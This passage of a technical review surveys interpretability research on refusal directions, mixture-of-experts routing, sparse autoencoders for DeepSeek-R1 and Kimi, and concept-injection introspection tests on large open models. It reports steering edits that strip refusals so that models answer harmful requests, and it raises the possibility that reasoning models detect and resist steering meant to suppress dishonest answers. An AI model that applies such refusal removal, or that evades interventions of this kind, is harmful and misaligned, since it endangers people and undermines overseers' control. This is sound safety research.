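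Yet adding any of the eleven directions to that model made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Directions from requests that humanised the model produced replies about not being human, while safety directions produced replies about harm or illegality. Showing that a direction is sufficient to cause refusal is therefore weak evidence that it is *the* refusal direction.

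The kinds of refusal differed more when directions were removed. Without the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds suppressed between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model, which suggests that the kinds share a large component. Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where the kinds of refusal might separate further.

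### Does the effect shrink with size?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which one option was a refusal. The peak effect shrank as the models grew. They summarised the trend as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ the parameter count. With $x$ in billions, the curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. It also gives 0.08 at 405B, so even at face value it predicts no further loss beyond 70B. A curve with three adjustable constants and only three data points would fit almost any decline of this kind, though.

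The decline may also come from the units used to measure steering strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that, across Qwen3 models of different sizes, the length of a raw steering vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size. The same nominal strength is therefore a stronger intervention in some models than in others. None of the paper's four alternative analyses showed a significant trend with size. The study covered concepts in general rather than refusal, but the problem with units applies to any steering vector.

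### Two effects of one vector

In a mixture-of-experts model, a steering vector can change which experts process a token, just as the noise in causal tracing can. If two experts have router scores of 2.1 and 2.0, lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 swaps their ranking. The model's answer may then change because the same experts receive different activations or because the token is sent to other experts.

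Let $F(h, S)$ be how strongly the model leans towards refusing when the experts in $S$ process the activations $h$, and let $S(h)$ be the experts that the router picks for $h$. The effect of adding $v$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{direct effect} = F(h+v,\,S(h)) - F(h,\,S(h))$$

$$\text{routing effect} = F(h+v,\,S(h+v)) - F(h+v,\,S(h))$$

Suppose the model's leaning is 4 in a normal run, −2 after the edit if the original experts stay in place, and 3 after the edit if the routing can change. The direct effect is −6 and the routing effect is +5, for a total of −1. An experimenter who measured only the total would wrongly conclude that the direction hardly matters in this model.

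Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, applied the same steering vectors to six mixture-of-experts models with 7.6 to 46.7 billion parameters, both with the router's scores free to change and with them held close to those of an unedited run. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Unedited | Steered, router free | Steered, routing preserved |
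|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8.5% | 13.5% | 77.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12.0% | 19.5% | 59.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6.5% | 9.5% | 35.0% |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 9.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.0% | 15.5% | 73.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.5% | 9.5% | 35.5% |
| Average | 8.9% | 14.6% | 53.3% |

These models appear to have a usable refusal direction, but a test that leaves the router free to change experts could miss it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the technique for preserving routing also alters the activations. A separate check on Mixtral also supports this. Four existing steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average when the router was free, and 51.8% when the model kept its original choice of experts.

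DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained the most, and it is the only one of the six models with shared experts, which DeepSeek-V3 also has. One model is too little evidence to conclude that shared experts caused the larger gain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that routing depends more on a request's topic than on whether the model refuses it. In gpt-oss-20b, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request shared 7.92 of their top eight experts per layer, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.34. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3 (7.18 against 6.71). Harmful intent had some effect, since rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one on the same topic changed the routing, though less than half as much as switching to an unrelated request. If routing depends mostly on topic, a steering vector that disturbs it may send tokens to experts poorly suited to the request, which would explain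 why steering fails.

### Conflicting results on Mixtral and gpt-oss

By contrast, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) conclude in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that routing doesn't interfere with steering. They steered gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE (about 7 billion parameters) with a plain mean-difference vector, without constraining the router. Across three system-prompt settings, the steered models answered 66–94% of 100 harmful requests.

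Both studies include gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral. With no system prompt, Marbut and colleagues report success rates of 94% on gpt-oss-20b and 92% on Mixtral, compared with 9.5% and 19.5% in the table for a free router. Stricter grading could explain part of the gap on Mixtral, which answered 46% of requests in one study and 12% in the other before any steering, but not much of the gap on gpt-oss-20b, where the rates before steering were 10% and 6.5%.

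The most likely explanation is that the edits differed. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate method to compute their vectors and edited many layers at once, so disturbances in routing could build up more easily. In Mixtral, the changes in router scores did tend to grow towards the later layers, but neither study varied the number of edited layers to test this explanation. For now, interference from the router seems to come from particular edits and not to affect every mixture-of-experts model. Marbut and colleagues measured only the total effect, so we can't tell from their high success rates how much of it passed through the router.

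### How much of refusal is in the experts?

Marbut and colleagues also computed steering vectors from the output of a single expert. On average, these vectors achieved 78% of the full vector's success rate when the researchers could choose the expert's location freely, and 54% when the expert had to be at the full vector's location. These percentages include requests that the models would have answered without steering. The unedited models already reach about 27% of the full vector's success rate. Counting only the increase over the unedited models, the published figures work out to roughly 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the single-expert vector at the full vector's location never did better than no steering.

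Some experts' outputs contain a good deal of the refusal signal, but much of it is elsewhere in the layer. Recovery at the fixed location also fell when a system prompt told the model to be safe. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals that come from instructions in the prompt, while the experts handle those learned in training, but they haven't tested attention separately. A strong signal in an expert's output also doesn't show that the expert created it, since the expert may be passing it on from earlier layers.

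Choosing the experts that the router favoured for harmful requests was also a poor way to find effective directions. It worked better than choosing experts at random in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. This fits the finding that routing depends mostly on the topic.

*Mixture of Tunable Experts* (Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues, 2025) tied some of DeepSeek-R1's refusals to particular experts. This is direct evidence that experts contribute to refusal in a model of the 400B class, but the study didn't measure or edit the refusal direction, so several experts could all write to one direction or each write to its own. Many of the refusals concerned politically sensitive events, and findings on eleven kinds of refusal in smaller models suggest that these might not share a direction with refusals of dangerous requests.

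Llama-3.1-405B would be the simplest 400B-class model in which to test the direction itself, because it has no router. A positive result would mean more if the study also compared directions from several kinds of refusal, because many of them pass the sufficiency test in a 9B model. In DeepSeek-V3, a weak effect would mean little unless the experimenter also measured it with the routing held fixed. R1 would be even harder to test, because it responds to steering in some unusual ways.

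## What changes when the large model is a reasoning model built from experts?

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) reports two responses to steering in DeepSeek-R1 that Goodfire's researchers hadn't seen in non-reasoning models. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, steered the full 671-billion-parameter model using features found by sparse autoencoders. Steering failed at the start of the chain of thought, and for some features, stronger steering restored the model's original behaviour before the output became incoherent. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of either effect. The cause is unclear because R1 differs from the usual small models in size, architecture, training and possibly numerical precision.

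### How a sparse autoencoder works

To build a probe or a refusal vector, a researcher has to choose a concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a long list of directions from the activations alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one stands for. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, use the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

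Here $x$ is one activation vector. The encoder turns it into a *sparse code* $f(x)$, a list with one number for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so most features are off for any given token. The decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get the *reconstruction* $\hat x$. Training minimises

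$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises large codes. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the autoencoder has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The codes $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$ both reconstruct the activation exactly. But the sum in the second term is 7 for the first code and 5 for the second, so training favours the second code, which has a single active feature.

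The steering vector for feature $i$ is $\gamma f_i^{\max} d_i$, where $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's largest value on a sample of text and $\gamma$ sets the strength.

Galichin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the small distilled models. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream. About 85 features are active on an average token, and the reconstruction explains 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Judging an autoencoder requires at least these two figures, because having few active features is no use if they leave out much of what the model computed.

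### Two autoencoders for R1

Goodfire trained two autoencoders on R1's activations, one using its own dataset of reasoning problems and the other using OpenR1-Math, a public dataset of mathematical reasoning. The released files are labelled for layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. Goodfire describes the autoencoders as the first public ones for a true reasoning model, and for any model of this size. It also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature, because few outside researchers can run R1.

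Some features appear to correspond to behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as *backtracking*, where the model abandons a line of thought and tries another. Goodfire calls the autoencoders state-of-the-art but doesn't report their reconstruction error or average number of active features in either the announcement or the release card. According to the card, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one autoencoder and later replaced it.

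### Steering fails before "Okay, so"

Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response. This didn't work with R1, so the researchers had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In one example, they gave R1 the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?" and strengthened a division feature to make the model replace multiplication with division. They tried strengths up to 10 and marked the ones that worked.

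They hypothesize that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt. More than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", so such phrases would have appeared constantly in its training. They also found *attention sinks*, tokens with much stronger activations than usual, towards the end of the opening. In other models, they normally find these at the very beginning of the response. The mix of active features also changed sharply between the prompt and opening and the rest of the chain of thought, and again at the final answer.

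The opening phrase may not be enough to produce the effect. The distilled 8B model also begins with "Okay, so", and Galichin and colleagues, who describe steering it during generation, don't mention needing to wait. But they weren't testing this, and someone steering a whole 1,500-token response could easily miss a failure in the first ten tokens.

### Too much steering restores the original answer

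As steering gets stronger, most models' output focuses more and more on the chosen concept and then becomes incoherent. For some R1 features, Goodfire saw an extra stage before incoherence, in which the model returned to its unsteered behaviour. For example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortens R1's thinking about the question "What is the meaning of life?" within a range of steering strengths but not above it.

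The usual side effects of steering don't explain this. Each layer rescales the vectors it reads to a standard size, so a large steering vector dominates the result. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the original activation and three times as long, the rescaled sum has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the steering vector. That would make the model fixate and then produce nonsense, but it wouldn't make the model recover.

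Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for this. Reasoning models often backtrack when an approach isn't working, so their training might reward some ability to detect their own confusion. If reasoning models in general can do this, they might also work around attempts to suppress dishonest answers, which would matter for safety.

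Expert routing could be a more ordinary explanation for why R1 reverts to its original behaviour under strong steering. A steering vector can change which experts process a token, as it does in some refusal experiments, and beyond a certain strength the new experts might respond less to the feature. An experimenter could test this by steering R1 with its routing held fixed. If R1 no longer reverted, the change in routing would be the likely cause.

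Goodfire says it hadn't systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or why, and it gives one worked example of each. It is comparing against its own experience with other models, including dense ones as small as Llama-3-8B, which it studied in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work on very large models. That calls for caution about the quality of the features, but less about these two effects, because they make steering look harder.

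### A non-reasoning model that corrects itself

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model. They asked it to explain everyday topics while steering it with an unrelated feature. In one case, they asked about probability while steering with a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability while the steering was still on.

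The 70B model made such successful restarts in 3.8% of its responses, and each of four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. So a model can resist steering without reasoning training, though McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap between the models. Murat Cubuktepe worked on both this study and Goodfire's R1 autoencoders, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.

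Their controls are directly relevant to Goodfire's hypothesis. When they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections worked. With steering on, it corrected itself only 2–3% of the time, and about half of those corrections worked. Llama therefore seems to correct itself mainly in response to its own off-topic text, not to the disturbance in its activations. But after a correction, the recent on-topic text explained only about half of how well it stayed on topic.

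Llama's behavior only partly resembles R1's. Llama restarted most often at medium steering strengths and repeated itself at higher ones, and no return to normal answers in between was reported. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only restarts that the model put into words, whereas R1's change appeared when comparing runs at increasing strengths. R1 could be doing the same thing without putting it into words, or something quite different.

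### Steering R1 through two experts

*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025), by Wang, Chen and colleagues from Tencent and Zhejiang University, is the closest thing to an independent follow-up on the full R1. They looked for experts that the router picks mainly when the model opens its chain of thought, and multiplied the router's weight for those experts whenever it picked them. The two highest-ranked were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. The method doesn't use an autoencoder or add a vector.

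The table shows R1's accuracy, in percent, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Multiplier | Top expert | Top two | Top five | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 64 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| 256 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| 512 | 63.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |

With the best setting, the edited model solved three more problems than the unedited model. Wang and colleagues chose that setting on the same 30 problems, which biases the result upward, but the edited model also solved three more on AIME 2025. Outside mathematics, the same edit lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on physics questions, raised it by 0.9 on chemistry and left biology unchanged. The edit seems to have a small, real effect on competition mathematics, but the results are noisy.

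At too high a strength, the model repeated meaningless tokens, and the paper doesn't report a return to normal behaviour before that. Accuracy for the top expert returns to about 73% after a peak of 80%, but accuracy for the random experts fluctuates just as much, so accuracy on 30 problems is too noisy to show a reversion of the kind Goodfire described. Someone would have to read the outputs at each strength to find one.

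### Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a later autoencoder for a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. According to Goodfire, a useful autoencoder needs tens of millions of tokens for a small model but billions for a model this size. Goodfire therefore collected activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting that many takes about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each.

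The article is mainly about that engineering. It shows that the researchers could turn features up or down while the model was writing its chain of thought, which is harder to influence through the prompt. But the written account doesn't report the reconstruction error, the success rate for steering, or whether Kimi K2 Thinking showed either of the effects seen in R1. If Kimi did, the effects would be less likely to come from a quirk of DeepSeek's training, but they could still be specific to very large reasoning models built from experts, since Kimi is one too.

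### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

A feature labelled "backtracking" might detect backtracking itself or just the word "Wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) that sparsity pushes autoencoders towards detecting the word. In their simplified model, a reasoning trace produces one strong component for a recurring cue such as "Wait", plus a remainder spread over many directions because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways.

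Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the remainder, also of length 1, is spread over 100 perpendicular directions at 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and perpendicular features of unit length, the best code shrinks every component by 0.2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue shrinks to 0.8 and the remainder to zero, even though the remainder made up half of the squared length.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. In the distilled R1 8B model, for which they used the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, 77% did with one reasoning dataset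 and 59% with the other.

For 248 of the remaining features, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write ordinary text that would activate the feature and rewrite reasoning traces so that they wouldn't activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is strict, and they accept that reasoning could still be spread over many features at once. But nobody seems to have tested the features of the full R1 this way, so their labels are best read as descriptions of the text that activates them.

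Galichin and colleagues are more optimistic. They found 46 features linked to uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and strengthening the best one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%. But they searched for these features using words such as "maybe" and "wait", so a feature that only detects such words would also have scored well. Strengthening a feature may also raise accuracy by making the model write "wait" more often, even if the feature doesn't represent uncertainty or reflection. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) is another study that aims to explain R1 but uses distilled versions of it, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

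### Five ways a finding can generalise

Before asking why R1 differs, one has to say in what respect it does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- *Functional*: components in both models do the same job.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
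- *Positional*: they sit at the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Relational*: they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on an earlier head that looks back one token.
- *Configurational*: they correspond to a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations.

Only functional correspondence is strictly necessary for two mechanisms to count as the same, according to Trott. The others make the match more informative.

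To test the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting points. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size. Their location varied much more than their timing, even between runs of the same model on the same data. So scale isn't the only reason to search for the right layer again in each new model.

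Under this scheme, the belief-tracking result on Llama-3.1-405B supports a functional and relational match with the 70B model, since the same steps depend on each other in the same way in both models. The autoencoder results on R1 support at most a functional match with the distilled models, because both seem to have features for backtracking. Both autoencoders sit about 60% of the way through their models, but the researchers chose those layers, so this isn't evidence of a positional match.

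### Which comparisons would isolate a cause?

Comparing R1 with Llama-3-8B changes everything at once. These comparisons would change less:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero | Architecture and size | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Architecture and size | Later training as a whole |
| Llama-3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B | Dense design, similar training | Size |
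| R1 with free and with fixed routing | Parameters and prompts | The choice of experts |
| One model at 16-bit and at 8-bit precision | Training, architecture and size | Numerical precision |

V3 and R1 are the natural models to compare when testing whether Goodfire's two effects come from reasoning training. An experimenter should steer V3 from its first token, and again after making it begin its answer with "Okay, so the user has asked", to check whether those words alone make a difference. But V3 was also trained as a chat model, so a difference between it and R1 wouldn't necessarily be due to reasoning. Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero is cleaner, because DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning (training by reward) directly to V3-Base.

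Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of V3-Base and R1-Zero and found 86.0% of the parameters effectively unchanged. The remaining 14% of the 671 billion parameters is about 94 billion. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, left only 6–15% unchanged in the models they checked. R1's training included both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so its weights have probably moved further from V3-Base than R1-Zero's have. In smaller models, reinforcement learning changed parameters in nearly every weight matrix, so there may be no small set of layers in which to look for the difference. A sparse change in weights can also have a large effect on activations, since a change in one layer alters what every later layer receives.

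Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, show how to compare the activations themselves. Features from two separately trained autoencoders don't line up, so they trained a single one on activations from a model before, during and after reinforcement learning. They could then measure how far the average activation $\bar a_f$ of each feature $f$ moved between the first checkpoint and the last:

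$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the changes were small and grew towards the last layers. The features that became stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of equations. When Du and colleagues added those features' directions to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

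R1's first oddity could therefore plausibly come from a learned format, since an opening that appears in over 95% of traces is a formatting pattern. But this is weak evidence about a model over 400 times the size. When Du and colleagues continued training their smaller model for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format did improve, from 30.0% to 40.8%, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 8,000 steps. Training one shared autoencoder on V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 would be expensive, but Goodfire's work shows that collecting the activations is feasible.

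Klagges and colleagues blended the updated V3 with R1 in varying proportions. Blends with at least 50.4% of R1 usually produced R1-style reasoning traces, and those with less generally didn't. Steering a series of these blends would show whether Goodfire's effects appear at the same proportion of R1. Another of their hybrids, which anyone can download, takes only its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3. It does about as well as R1 on their benchmarks with 40% fewer output tokens. If it also reverts when over-steered, R1's attention layers aren't needed for the effect.

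Comparing the three Llama-3.1 models would test the effect of size without experts or reasoning training. The comparison doesn't require an autoencoder for the 405B model. McKenzie and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts, and the model recovered in 3.6% of responses, almost the same rate as with autoencoder features. If Llama-3.1-405B returned to its original behaviour when over-steered, that would show that neither experts nor reasoning training is necessary for this recovery.

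*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, and that the difference is larger when the router picks a smaller share of the experts. R1's features might therefore look cleaner than a dense model's because of its architecture, even if its reasoning training had no effect. Numerical precision is the least likely cause, since belief tracking in Llama-3.1-405B survived at INT8, but Goodfire doesn't report the precision at which it ran R1.

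The causes could also have an effect only in combination. The distilled models help separate them, because they add reasoning training to small dense models. Galichin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled R1 version by training an autoencoder on the base model and then adapting it in stages. None of their 46 features was present at the start. 4% were present after they switched to reasoning text, and 60% were present after they also switched to the distilled model. So reasoning training seems to create or reshape features in an 8B model, even if some of them only detect words.

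If R1 showed Goodfire's effects but neither V3 nor the distilled models did, reasoning training would seem to need size or experts as well to produce them. The training method could also explain why the distilled models lacked the effects, because they learned by imitating R1's outputs, not by reinforcement learning. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it tried to correct itself more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded did not rise. A distilled model might likewise pick up R1's habit of writing "Wait" without whatever makes R1 recover.

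## Can Llama-3.1-405B detect a concept injected into its activations?

Two direct tests gave conflicting results. In one, Llama had no successes in 400 trials. In the other, it reported the injection in up to 31.7% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and never reported one in 50 trials without an injection. Both were attempts to repeat a finding about Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The finding therefore started in a large model, and researchers have since looked for it in open models with about one billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests also bear on Goodfire's hypothesis that R1 detects when its activations are badly disturbed, because the experimenters ask the model whether it notices anything.

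### The original experiment on Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" just before the model's response, then subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}$$

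Lindsey calls this use of steering *concept injection*.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok". The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers.

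Another model grades the response, which counts as a success only if it meets four criteria:

- It affirms that there is an injected thought.
- It names the concept correctly.
- It reports the injection before mentioning the concept.
- It is coherent.

The third criterion is needed because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one trial that failed this criterion, Claude denied any injection, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then wrote that this was odd.

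Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Most other Claude models did worse, and their success was not strongly related to their general capability. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, often reported injections when there were none and did no better when there was one. Lindsey concluded that this training, called post-training, is key to the ability.

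Opus 4.1 also sometimes reported an injection when the vector had no obvious meaning. Random vectors triggered a report in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a high strength. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding it, and the words the model then named ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no visible pattern. These results were an early hint that a model might detect an injection without being able to identify what was injected.

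### No successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. The model ran at FP8 precision on eight rented GPUs. The researcher tested two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, a layer chosen to match the depth that had worked in Claude. They used five injection strengths from 5 to 18 and ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses on the four criteria.

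None of the 400 responses met all four criteria, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false report. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100 also produced no successes.

At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text in which the concept didn't appear. Above a strength of about 11 for "all caps", or a lower strength for "love", the concept appeared but the text became incoherent. One response to the "love" vector included "What a lovely. No, a beautiful That is lovely that!" At some strengths, Opus names the concept and stays coherent. The researcher tried more closely spaced strengths around the transition in Llama and found none at which it did the same.

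The post's author concludes that introspective awareness, as Lindsey measures it, isn't a general property of large post-trained models. The author suspects it comes from Anthropic's post-training, probably from the assistant character this training gives the most capable Claude models. The author holds this view only weakly, and lists the reduced precision, the injection software and the choice of just two concepts as possible reasons for the failure. The experiment also didn't vary post-training. Claude and Llama differ in many other ways, so even a confirmed failure in Llama wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

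### Llama and Qwen on 821 concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used the same prompt on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and, for comparison, the smaller Qwen3-235B. They tested both models with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more, and injected each concept into Llama at every tenth layer from 20 to 90.

| | Llama-3.1-405B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
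| Injection trials | 26,272 | 61,575 |
| Highest detection rate | 31.7% (layer 30) | 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 4.3% (layer 70) | 3.6% (layer 80) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 12.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Lowest rate of correct naming | 0.7% (layer 80) | 1.3% (layer 80) |
| False reports without injection | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 |

These rates are averaged over several injection strengths and exclude incoherent responses. In Llama, coherence dropped sharply around layers 50 to 60, so the rates there cover only the trials that stayed coherent despite the steering. Lederman and Mahowald tested strengths from 3 to 11 but base their main result on 7 to 10, partly because weaker injections did not reach 25% detection at any layer. This choice makes the headline rates somewhat favourable, but it can't explain why Llama never reported an injection in the control trials.

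Naming the concept correctly is also easier here than in Lindsey's experiment. The grader was told to be very lenient, so "animal" would count as correct for "deer" and "cold" for "snow". The naming rate also includes answers that mention the concept without first reporting the injection. The two Llama studies therefore differ in scoring as well as in layers and concepts, and they may disagree less than they seem to.

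### Why do the models guess "apple"?

Both models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. In Qwen, 74.8% of the wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both. Lindsey had found a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When that model falsely reported an injection in control trials, its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

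Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can detect that something unusual has happened but not what. It then guesses the concept, and the guess is right mainly when the steering itself makes the model more likely to produce the injected word. If so, wrong guesses should be words the model is generally likely to produce. In both Llama and Qwen, wrong guesses did tend to be more concrete, more positive and more common than the injected concepts.

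"Apple" is a natural default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01% and is more likely to say "Cloud", so Lederman and Mahowald have no firm explanation for why Llama guesses "apple" as the injected concept.

The lenient grading also weakens one of their arguments. They expect a content-sensitive mechanism to produce wrong guesses related to the injected concept, and they find none. But the grader counted related guesses as correct, so the wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated. The dominance of a single word in Qwen is harder to explain by lenient grading.

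Their other experiments test more directly whether detection and naming can vary independently. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. Neither model made a false report in the control trials, even with this odd word in the conversation. In Llama at layer 40, the change raised detection from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct naming from 8.1% to 17.4%. Naming more than doubled while detection rose by about a quarter, though the gains in percentage points were similar.

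Two experiments, run only on Qwen, most clearly separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often, at least for injections at layer 50 and later. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43, possibly because the steering takes time to overcome the default guess. Nobody seems to have run either test on Llama-3.1-405B.

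### Would a steered model agree to anything?

Steering might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, in which case its report of an injection would be weak evidence that it detected one. Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Lederman and Mahowald did the same with 20 questions on Llama-3.1-405B, using the ten concepts it had detected most often. Without steering, Llama answered no to 19 of them. With steering, "Do snakes have eyelids?" was the only one of the 19 to get many yes answers (11.2%). Llama answered yes to the remaining question, whether household fires can destroy diamonds, without steering, but only 30.1% of the time with it. So steering doesn't make Llama answer yes to every question.

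Questions that resemble the original prompt are a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered models a transcript of a researcher talking to a different AI model, and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript gives no evidence either way, so the answer should be no. At many layers, the steered models reported an injection in the other model about as often as in themselves. At those layers, the original result may come from a tendency to answer yes to this kind of question.

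Lederman and Mahowald also told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. With injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so they think that some real detection remains. The published rates for hands and cows are only for Qwen, so the transcript test is the most demanding control on Llama.

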